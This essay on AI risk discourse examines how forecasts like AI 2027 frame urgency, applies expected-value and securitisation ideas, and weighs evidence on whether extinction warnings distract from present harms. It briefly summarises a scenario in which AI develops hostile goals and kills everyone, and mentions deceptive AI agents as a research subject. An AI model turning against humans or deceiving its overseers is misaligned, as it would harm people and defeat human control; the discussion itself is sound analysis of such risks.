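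A close rival leaves the leader less time for caution. A company with a six-month lead can pause for safety work for nearly six months and still be first. In AI 2027, China's leading company is about six months behind OpenBrain until Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's latest model in February 2027. People draw opposite conclusions from competition with China. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to guard its laboratories and stay ahead. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that one reason to pause was that China could probably steal the recipe for a superhuman AI researcher if an American company trained one soon.

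Writers also compare AI with dangers that people already fear, as the Center for AI Safety did with pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison makes the danger sound severe, but it also suggests that governments can control it. After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, warning that many of the people building advanced AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade, the New York Times published an editorial titled "Humanity Has Avoided Apocalypse Before. Let's Do It Again." Prospect doubted the parallel because people restrained nuclear weapons after seeing what the bombs did, whereas they would have to restrain AI before seeing any such destruction.

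Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is less useful for showing that time is short, since the world has lived with the bomb for about eighty years. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes that point by contrasting AI with climate change. He told the British magazine New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but has no guarantee of as much time with AI.

### Alarm without a plan

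People can believe that a danger is grave and close and still do nothing. Robert Benford and David Snow, sociologists who study protest movements, use "motivational framing" for the part of a movement's message that gives people a reason to take part. Hudson, in *Motivational framing*, quotes a description of it as a "call to arms". Benford and Snow list four vocabularies that do this work, which Benford had found among campaigners for nuclear disarmament:

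- Severity: how bad the problem is.
- Urgency: how soon people must act.
- Efficacy: why acting would make a difference.
- Propriety: why it is this audience's place or duty to act.

*AI 2027* is strong on the first two and weak on the others. The ending in which everyone dies shows readers how bad things could get and roughly when. The happier ending depends on the American government stepping in, so it gives a president something to do, but not ordinary people in the United States or elsewhere. The forecasters weren't trying to start a movement, but readers who take the scenario seriously will still want to know what they can do.

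The same team, the AI Futures Project, later tried to supply an answer in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. Its subtitle, "The least bad plan we currently know of", is only a modest claim of efficacy. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has also set out what he thinks AI legislation should include and described steps his company has already taken. Zvi wrote in November that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. He concluded that people need more time, so for him efficacy depends on whether anyone can slow AI down.

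Polls suggest that alarm about AI can grow without leading to much action. According to YouGov figures in New Humanist, the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023. Yet the magazine noted, before the break-ins of 2026, that AI had prompted only a few small protests, whereas climate change and nuclear weapons had drawn crowds. It suggested that people hesitate to oppose a technology that might cure someone they love. Benford and Snow's list gives another explanation, that people don't see how protesting would help. The polls can't show which explanation is right, because the pollsters didn't ask about either.

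Propriety varies greatly with the audience. An engineer at an AI company can refuse a project or resign, as Coxon did, and feel that it is her place to do so. Most chatbot users have no such choice. Hudson remarks that what motivates some people will demotivate others, and a description of imminent extinction could easily do either.

### Working out what to do first

Many people who want governments to prioritize AI's gravest risks rely on expected value. They multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability, then compare the results. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the method.

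Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people alive, and that a new disease will certainly kill one million people this year. The expected loss from AI is 80 million lives, eighty times the loss from the disease. The chance of catastrophe would have to fall to 1 in 8,000 for the two to be equal. So the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. The title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, sums up this idea.

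A government can't simply abolish either problem, though, so if it has one team of experts to assign, it has to compare what the team would achieve on each. Suppose the team could either save half of the disease's victims, which is 500,000 people, or cut the risk from AI by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, which would save eight million lives on average. The table shows how the choice changes with the assumptions about AI.

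| Case | Chance of catastrophe | Share of the risk the team removes | Expected lives saved | Better use of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | A tenth | 8,000,000 | AI |
| Catastrophe less likely | 0.01% | A tenth | 80,000 | The disease |
| Work less effective | 1% | A thousandth | 80,000 | The disease |
| Catastrophe more likely, work less effective | 10% | A thousandth | 800,000 | AI |

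A hundredfold error about the benefit of work to reduce a risk matters just as much as one about the risk itself, but public arguments are mostly about the risk.

Delay can also reverse the order. Suppose the team could work on one problem this year and the other next year. The disease's victims will die unless the team helps them this year. If work on AI would be 99% as effective next year, postponing it would lose 80,000 expected lives, so the team should start with the disease even though AI is the larger problem. If the work would be only 90% as effective, postponing it would lose 800,000, and the team should start with AI. If a point of no return falls within the year, postponing the work would lose all eight million.

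Each device that makes a risk seem urgent is therefore a claim about part of this calculation. A comparison with nuclear war is about the size of the loss, while dates, rivals and points of no return are about the harm from waiting. Even together, these claims don't show how much good the team would do.

#### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected value gives strange results when the stakes are vast and the chances are tiny. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises you a fantastic reward tomorrow. You are almost certain he is lying. But if you decide by multiplying the reward by the chance that he is honest, he can always promise enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. Most people think you should keep the wallet, so they conclude that the method is flawed. Critics make the same objection to expected-value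 arguments about extinction, especially when advocates count all the people who might live in the future as well as the eight billion alive now.

People who worry about AI usually reply that their estimates aren't tiny. New Humanist cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5% chance that superintelligence, if built, would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which may include outcomes short of extinction. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. But Yann LeCun, another prominent computer scientist, puts the risk below that of an asteroid strike.

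These numbers are judgements, since there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate a probability. But the reply does answer the objection that the whole argument depends on a tiny probability. In the example, if the team can remove a tenth of the risk, AI ranks first whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 1,600. AI would therefore rank first at either 5% or 25%, while LeCun's figure could be above or below the threshold.

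The Pascal's mugging objection has more force against individual efforts than against government action. Even when a catastrophe is quite likely, the chance that one donor or one voter prevents it can be extremely small, so the objection may be a reasonable worry for someone choosing a charity. A government that can stop a training run has a much better chance of preventing the catastrophe, so the objection may be a poor excuse for a minister who doesn't act.

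### Speaking of security

In a 1998 book, the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of what happens when someone presents an issue as a matter of survival. They called the process securitisation. Stritzel (2007) quotes a definition from Buzan and Wæver in which a political community comes to "treat something as an existential threat to a valued referent object". The referent object is whatever needs protecting, such as a state, a species or humanity. An urgent call for exceptional measures follows.

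Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes how a speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that a threat endangers the referent object's survival. If the audience, which may be the public or other officials, accepts this claim, emergency measures beyond the normal rules of politics become legitimate. Until then, the speaker has made only a "securitising move". Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments treat accidents as an ordinary problem and have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

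AI warnings easily meet the first conditions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres on the "existential threat" from the "runaway development of AI without guardrails". He has authority, named a threat to survival and addressed world leaders. But he asked them for a model of governance, and regulation has been slow to follow.

The audience has sometimes accepted at least the wording. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in her annual address to the European Parliament. Bareis and Ackerl treat her speech as a sign that the narrative of catastrophic AI is "materializing in policy decisions". But the European Union regulated AI through the AI Act, which went through the usual votes in Parliament and the Council. By the theory's standard, that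 was ordinary politics, despite the alarming language.

#### Threats and risks

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied American debates more systematically. They labelled passages from 25 texts by government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, using 30 codes such as "risk" and "adversary". They distinguish two ways of talking about security. Speaking of a threat means naming an enemy and calling for exceptional action, while speaking of a risk means describing conditions that might lead to harm and calling for precautions, usually through regulation.

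Framing AI as a risk and framing it as a contest with an adversary were both common across the 25 texts. The code for "regulation" appeared together with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once, while "militarisation" appeared with "adversary" 18 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order was mostly about risk, and two of the texts didn't treat AI as a security issue at all. The technical organisations tended to describe a danger to all of humanity, which countries would need to cooperate to address. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that this conflicts with treating AI as a contest between nations, because competing states have trouble coordinating against a shared danger. They recommend managing AI as a risk within ordinary policy.

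The study helps explain how a rival strengthens a warning about AI. China is easier to present as an enemy than a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet, because it is a state with a government and spies. Once a writer introduces China, a diffuse risk becomes a threat from a particular country, and secrecy or emergency powers seem easier to justify. However, the study counts what speakers wrote and offers little evidence on whether audiences agreed, which a securitising move needs in order to succeed.

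Most AI warnings are securitising moves. Even a demand for a worldwide halt, though exceptional, would remain ordinary politics if legislatures debated and voted on it.

Buzan, Wæver and their colleagues generally preferred to keep issues out of the security category. New Humanist raises a similar concern, that democracies will reach for emergency powers and then find them hard to give up. Others answer that some dangers deserve exceptional treatment, and Critical Legal Thinking notes that critics of the theory say this about climate change. The theory can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't address whether a threat is real. *Existential security* (Hobson, 2023) finds the opposite gap among existential risk researchers, who tend to treat threats as objective facts and pay little attention to the social study of security.

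### A forecast with its date in the title

*AI 2027* attaches specific dates to its warning. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027 and surpasses humans at every task by the end of the year. In one ending, it kills everyone by mid-2030. But the forecasters thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times more slowly or more quickly.

*AI 2027* also includes invented details that its writers didn't think were likely. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that they tried to choose the most probable answers to the large questions and then had to fill in the rest. He put the chance that AIs would develop the particular goals in the story at perhaps 10 or 20%. Adding details makes a story less likely to be true, even though it makes the story easier to believe. If a plot depends on five independent events that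 each have a 50% chance, the whole plot has a chance of about 3%.

#### What happened

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extended the grading to mid-2026. The last row of the table uses METR's later estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
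| Leading company's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China merges its AI projects and concentrates its chips | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |
| China's lag behind the best American models | About six months | About four months on one index |
| Speed-up due to AI in November 2026 | Lower | Five months ahead of the scenario |

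This is a good record for such a detailed forecast, although the forecasters did most of the grading. The miss on China matters most for the plot, since rivalry between the two governments drives much of it. The last row is less certain than the others, because METR would not have been surprised if progress at Anthropic had sped up by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

#### How the date moved

Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts had been changing long before *AI 2027* came out. His median, the date by which he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, then 2027 by the end of 2022. It had slipped to 2028 when the scenario was published, and to December 2030 by January 2026.

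In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed the trend, bringing forward his median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November, when the team moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, it also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up as large as the one METR's estimate implied had been below 4% even in the team's most aggressive model.

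Forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, but readers who planned around any one of these dates would have had to change their plans several times in a year. Zvi advises distrusting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if nothing decisive happens in 2027.

#### In the newspapers

Newspapers covered the January revision under headlines such as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article reported that the new forecast put superintelligence in 2034 and gave no date for humanity's end. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the most likely year in its old forecast with a median from the new one.

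The most likely year for AGI is easily confused with the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. If she later gives a median of 2030, her forecast has moved by about a year, but a journalist who remembers only "2027" will report a delay of three. *AI 2027*'s forecasters admitted that they hadn't given their old medians much prominence, and they had also put the year in the title. People remember that title, even though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

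By November, the news coverage had reversed. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on the American defence site Defense One that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

*Expecting AGI*, a 2026 conference paper by Dominic Watters of the University of Sussex, sets out to identify which expectations about AGI appear in American national newspapers, how often they appear, how they have changed and what makes them seem credible. Watters argues that newspapers matter because most readers have few other ways to judge claims about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The abstract says that people present AGI as urgent and inevitable, and suggests that talk of it displaces deliberation about the present. The abstract reports aims but no results, so these ideas still need testing.

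#### Credibility

When a predicted catastrophe doesn't arrive on time, people may ignore the next warning. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists many earlier fears that didn't come true, from the fear after the First World War that ever deadlier weapons would end civilisation to later fears of overpopulation and exhausted resources. The article argues that people want technological apocalypses more often than they get them, but accepts that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. The list is also biased, because only a civilisation that survived could compile it.

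A forecast that first seems too early can later seem plausible. FutureSearch sent forecasters to meet the *AI 2027* team before publication. They found the story far-fetched and expected superhuman AI programmers to take longer to arrive. A year later, FutureSearch wrote that many of the story's predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. It also noted that the team had moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026.

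Cautious forecasts can also turn out wrong. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected events to clearly refute the company's prediction by mid-2027, and thought AI might make engineering inside the leading companies about twice as fast by early that year. In late 2026, METR estimated that overall progress at one of those companies had nearly doubled in speed, which is a larger change than doubling the speed of engineering alone. Redwood may still be right about AGI. It also noted that some of Anthropic's statements seemed to imply a probability above 50% and others didn't, which makes it hard to say what would count as a wrong prediction.

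People may also give a forecaster too much credit for a correct prediction. Astral Codex Ten introduced Kokotajlo through a 2021 post in which he had correctly predicted much about AI up to 2026. Manuel reposted half of the new scenario on an effective altruism forum and recommended it for newcomers and sceptics. A good record is a fair reason to listen to a forecaster, but Kokotajlo's successes were about matters such as chip controls and the cost of training. If AI does automate research in 2027, the forecast about speed will have been right, but whether AI will turn against people will still be an open question.

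Conversely, a wrong forecast on one measure may be weak evidence about the others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* doubted that forecasters as a group should change their views much after overestimating progress in 2025. It noted that people who expect AGI late don't always expect slow progress on tests, because some think the tests are a poor guide to how close AGI is.

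### Urgency in the other stories

Marc Andreessen's claim that holding AI back causes deaths also makes delay seem urgent. If AI could cure a disease, people are already dying every day that the cure is late.

The earlier arithmetic applies to this argument too. Suppose AI will one day prevent a million deaths a year, so that each year of delay means a million more people die. If a year's delay also reduced the chance of AI killing eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000, it would save more lives on average than were lost. Andreessen could answer that the danger is imaginary or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, but counting the patients who die in the meantime doesn't settle either question.

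Critics who focus on AI's present harms have the least need for a forecast. *Big Bang, Low Bar* cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A worker whose employer's software has wrongly docked her pay has already lost the money, so nobody has to estimate the probability of harm. These critics can also be fairly specific about which responses would work, since legislators know how to write disclosure rules and courts know how to award compensation.

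The harms AI already causes usually have no point of no return. If a government delays a law on workplace software by a year, more workers are harmed, but it can still pass the same law the next year. Officials who believe in both present and future dangers may therefore keep postponing action on the present ones, which have no deadline.

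## Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings have long feared that officials will keep putting off action on AI's present harms. They argue that talk of extinction uses up attention, money and political effort that would otherwise go to people AI is already hurting.

Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for slower AI development in September 2026. Lennard (2026) replied within days with *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in the American publication The Intercept. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because Americans of different parties were beginning to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms. Her argument doesn't require the executives to be lying, and she declines to guess what they believe,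 since even a sincere warning can draw attention away from existing harms.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In the 1950s, tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril, who works for AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives instead point to a much larger future harm, which makes the documented harms look small. He adds that politicians used to mean proven harms when they discussed AI's risks. Neither the American government's 2016 documents nor the European Commission's 2021 documents listed the collapse of society as a risk.

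Warnings of extinction crowd out present harms only if attention is limited and the warnings draw it away from those harms. They could instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, such as housing or tax.

### A limited supply of attention

In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk tried to explain why some social problems become famous while equally damaging ones stay obscure. They described problems as competing in "public arenas", such as newspapers, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many pages and reporters, and a parliamentary committee has only so many hours. The number of problems that receive serious attention therefore depends more on these capacities than on how many problems exist.

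Hilgartner and Bosk thought drama helped a problem win public attention, and human extinction is far more dramatic than a wrongly refused loan. They also noticed that people compete over how to define a problem as well as over which problem matters most. Campaigners against biased software and people who fear superintelligence compete with each other over what "AI risk" means, and both compete for attention with campaigners on war and the cost of living.

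Elke Weber and other psychologists have a similar hypothesis about individuals, called the "finite pool of worry." It holds that people can only worry so much, so growing fear of one danger reduces their fear of others. Sisco, Weber and colleagues tested it during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it less. People may likewise keep worrying about biased software even as they hear less about it.

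Extinction warnings might distract from present harms by changing what individuals worry about, what newspapers cover, what funders pay for, or how legislators spend their time. They could have some of these effects without the others, and researchers have studied the effect on individuals much more carefully than the rest.

### What five headlines did to people's worries

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

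Each experiment had four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant each would be. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines. The P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they ran many tests, some of which would produce low values by chance. Researchers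 usually want a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
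| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

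The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for immediate harm would be negative, but six of the seven are positive. Most of those six are small enough to be due to chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't reappear in June, when the sample was larger. June wasn't an exact repeat, since participants rated every statement about each kind of harm, rather than one picked at random as in May. A rough calculation from the June P value suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, though a small distraction effect on this measure remains possible.

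Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm as roughly equal. That rating would be odd for someone who had seriously imagined the end of humanity, so some participants may not have imagined it.

Hoes and Gilardi let participants rate both extinction and present harms highly, whereas a newspaper editor has to choose which gets the top half of the front page. They also had some participants rank outcomes or decide whether to sign a petition, which comes closer to forcing a choice, but their published test of distraction relies on the ratings.

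The experiments also lasted minutes, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. By February 2024 the participants had lived through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the news stories about both. If these had distracted them in 2023, another five headlines might have made little difference, and the control group would have been distracted too. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

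### Which warnings make people want to act

Warnings of extinction may not hold enough of the public's attention to crowd out other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of prominent warnings have failed to produce a mass movement. About 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, but when people rank AI against other problems, they put it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Google searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

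Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations:

- People avoid reminders of their own death and become defensive when they get one.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them.
- They remember and care about things they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Psychologists have good evidence for these tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues admit that nobody has shown them in responses to AI warnings.

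In October 2025, the same researchers tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages. For each question, they had to pick the message most likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one least likely to, rather than rate all four.

Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came next and were the most consistent, while those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did badly. Existential risk came last overall, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24. Mental health scored low largely because of one message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

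This test shows which messages people prefer, not how many would act on them. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Inequality, a present harm close to the centre of DAIR's story, also did poorly. A campaigner against discriminatory software may be losing the public's attention more to worries about jobs and children than to worries about extinction. Worry about jobs is also partly about the future, since many people who fear losing work to AI are still employed.

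Trippenbach and colleagues work in AI risk advocacy and want governments to prevent catastrophe as well as everyday harm. Two of the four are at the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilise the public about AI. Their advocacy makes their result a little more believable, because they had no obvious reason to want their gravest warning to come last. They have more of a stake in their proposed strategy of campaigning on jobs and children and using the resulting pressure to win rules that also guard against catastrophe. For instance, a law passed after a suicide linked to a chatbot might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They concede that politicians might stop at age limits.

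### How much of the news is about extinction?

Showing that news coverage of extinction crowds out coverage of other harms would require tracking both over time, but the available studies mostly provide totals. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles reporting harms from AI into one or more categories. The articles came from outlets in 27 countries and were published between January 2022 and October 2024.

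| Type of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about 1,180 of these articles. Even if every one of them had replaced an article about a present harm, present harms would still have dominated the coverage. But a front-page story and a short item inside each count as one article, and legislators may notice only the front page. The counts also rely on the model's labels, and when the researchers checked 1,060 of these by hand, they judged about 15% to be plainly wrong.

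The answer also depends on how a study categorizes articles. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted 12,385 articles from six countries using a different scheme, which puts extinction in the same category as ordinary malfunctions. That category covered 20% of the American articles. Within it, right-leaning outlets wrote more about mass harm and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about problems such as ChatGPT's weak safeguards. It would therefore be badly wrong to quote the 20% as the share of news about doom.

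Gloomy coverage may not come from people who warn about extinction either. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared newspapers in North America, China, India and the Middle East up to September 2024. North American stories about AI were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary lesson, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was overall. North American newspapers were also more negative than those elsewhere on other subjects. About 33% of their AI articles were negative, compared with 41% of their other articles. Piper and Pearman count both fears of extinction and complaints about bias as caution, so their figures can't show whether one displaces the other.

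The best data for 2025 and 2026 are about reported incidents. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of people harmed by their conversations with chatbots rose. Reports of malicious use, such as scams, had grown eightfold since 2022. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes and likewise finds some gaining coverage and others losing it. These shifts are largely from one present harm to another. If discrimination is disappearing from the news, coverage of deepfakes and chatbots is at least as plausible a cause as warnings of extinction.

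The OECD also tracks such reports on a website called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The site notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can happen when AI coverage as a whole grows. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 200 the next year, 80 of them about present harms. The share falls from 60% to 40%, but the number of stories about present harms rises by a third. A critic of extinction warnings could cite the falling share as evidence of distraction, and a defender could cite the rising total, but neither figure shows what the coverage would have been without the warnings.

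### Money and researchers

There seems to be no published count of grants by type of AI risk for 2025 or 2026, so nobody can say with confidence whether money for extinction research has reduced money for work on present harms. A few older grants are evidence against that claim. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That month it also renewed its support for DAIR with $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms.

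Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may have been under way before the warnings became prominent. The two groups were well known, and smaller ones may have had more trouble getting funded. But the grants make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely.

Where the money would otherwise have gone matters as much as the totals. Coefficient Giving's team exists to prevent global catastrophes, so if it stopped funding work on AI, it would more likely turn to pandemics than to workers whose employers' software has docked their pay. Extinction research may therefore take money mainly from work on other catastrophes. The distraction charge is most plausible for funders like the Ford Foundation, which already pays for work on social justice and could be persuaded to spend some of that money on superintelligence.

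It is also fairly plausible that warnings of extinction draw researchers' time away from present harms. A graduate student can write only one thesis, and a computer scientist who might have studied biased lending software may well choose to study deceptive AI agents if a fellowship pays for it. Nobody appears to have asked AI safety fellows what they would have worked on otherwise.

### Time in legislatures

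The charge that extinction warnings crowd out present harms is perhaps most serious in lawmaking, because lawmakers' time is scarcer than newspaper space. Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen's 2023 speech to the European Parliament. He writes that seconds after repeating the sentence about extinction, she praised voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed, and that within months she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

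The sequence fits his account but doesn't show that one event caused the other. A politician who worried that European companies were falling behind would also have wanted a weaker law. If warnings of extinction were meant to push present harms off the agenda, they failed, since the Act the European Union adopted in 2024 still covered software that employers use to choose staff and banks use to judge borrowers.

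*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a subtler way that warnings of extinction could distract from present harms. Companies can appear to welcome regulation by asking for strict rules on systems that might end the world, while the less powerful systems they already sell go unregulated. Legislators could then spend a lot of time on AI and still neglect most of the people it affects.

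The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four discussions about risk dealt with subjects connected to existential risk. The organisers answered that individual countries and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of labour makes sense if those countries and bodies do the work, but the summit had no power to require it.

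In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks but signed several others on more immediate matters, such as deepfakes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites him as proof that politicians can deal with present problems while they scrutinise proposals about future ones, and concludes that the evidence largely fails to support the distraction argument. Newsom's actions are a good counterexample to the claim that distraction always happens, but they don't rule it out altogether, since the legislature spent months on the vetoed bill that it might have spent on something else.

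A proper test would count bills, or better still committee hours, by type of risk over several years. No such count seems to exist for 2025 or 2026. It would be difficult to make because a bill that requires companies to report serious incidents, for example, could help with both present harms and extinction risks.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they mustn't distract policymakers from more immediate problems, which it said included cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. The article objects that a focus on immediate harms can also overlook present harms in poorer countries. It gives the example of Kenya, which suffered from misinformation campaigns before large language models existed, and quotes a warning about "minimizing future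 suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

### Can alarm about the future help?

The opposite hypothesis is that fear of future AI increases attention to everything AI does. A newspaper that hires an AI reporter because its editor is worried about superintelligence can also send her to investigate hiring software. A government that sets up a testing institute can have it test for discrimination. Hilgartner and Bosk's theory allows for this, because AI as a whole can take space from other subjects even though the total space is fixed.

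*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* takes this view. In economics, two goods are complements if wanting one makes people want the other, as with printers and ink. The post accepts that one worry sometimes displaces another, but advises readers to assume that claims of displacement are generally false, and cites Hoes and Gilardi. In February, their extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, as the post's view predicts, but in June the effect was weaker and could have been chance. The experiments are much stronger evidence that extinction warnings do little to reduce people's other worries than that they increase them.

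Other writers reject the division between present and future harms. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial dismissed existential risk from AI as "purely hypothetical", and *Big Bang, Low Bar* asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) proposes one such connection, which is that existing AI could make a catastrophe more likely without being one itself, as smoking does for heart attacks. For example, AI could spread so much false information that governments couldn't cooperate during a pandemic. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk uses similar reasoning. The Delphi study's list of 24 risks includes both discrimination and AI that acts against human goals.

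Some remedies address both present harms and the risk of extinction. Companies that have to report incidents, admit auditors and pay for the damage they cause have reason to be careful about small harms and large ones. Other remedies address only one, such as tracking advanced chips, which won't recover a worker's lost wages, or banning biased hiring software, which won't stop a superintelligence. An agency responsible for both problems would still have to divide its staff between them.

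Critics might also object to treating present harms as part of extinction risk. If discrimination matters because it could contribute to humanity's collapse, then a case of discrimination that threatens nobody's survival matters less. DAIR and AlgorithmWatch want governments to act on such cases because someone has been wronged.

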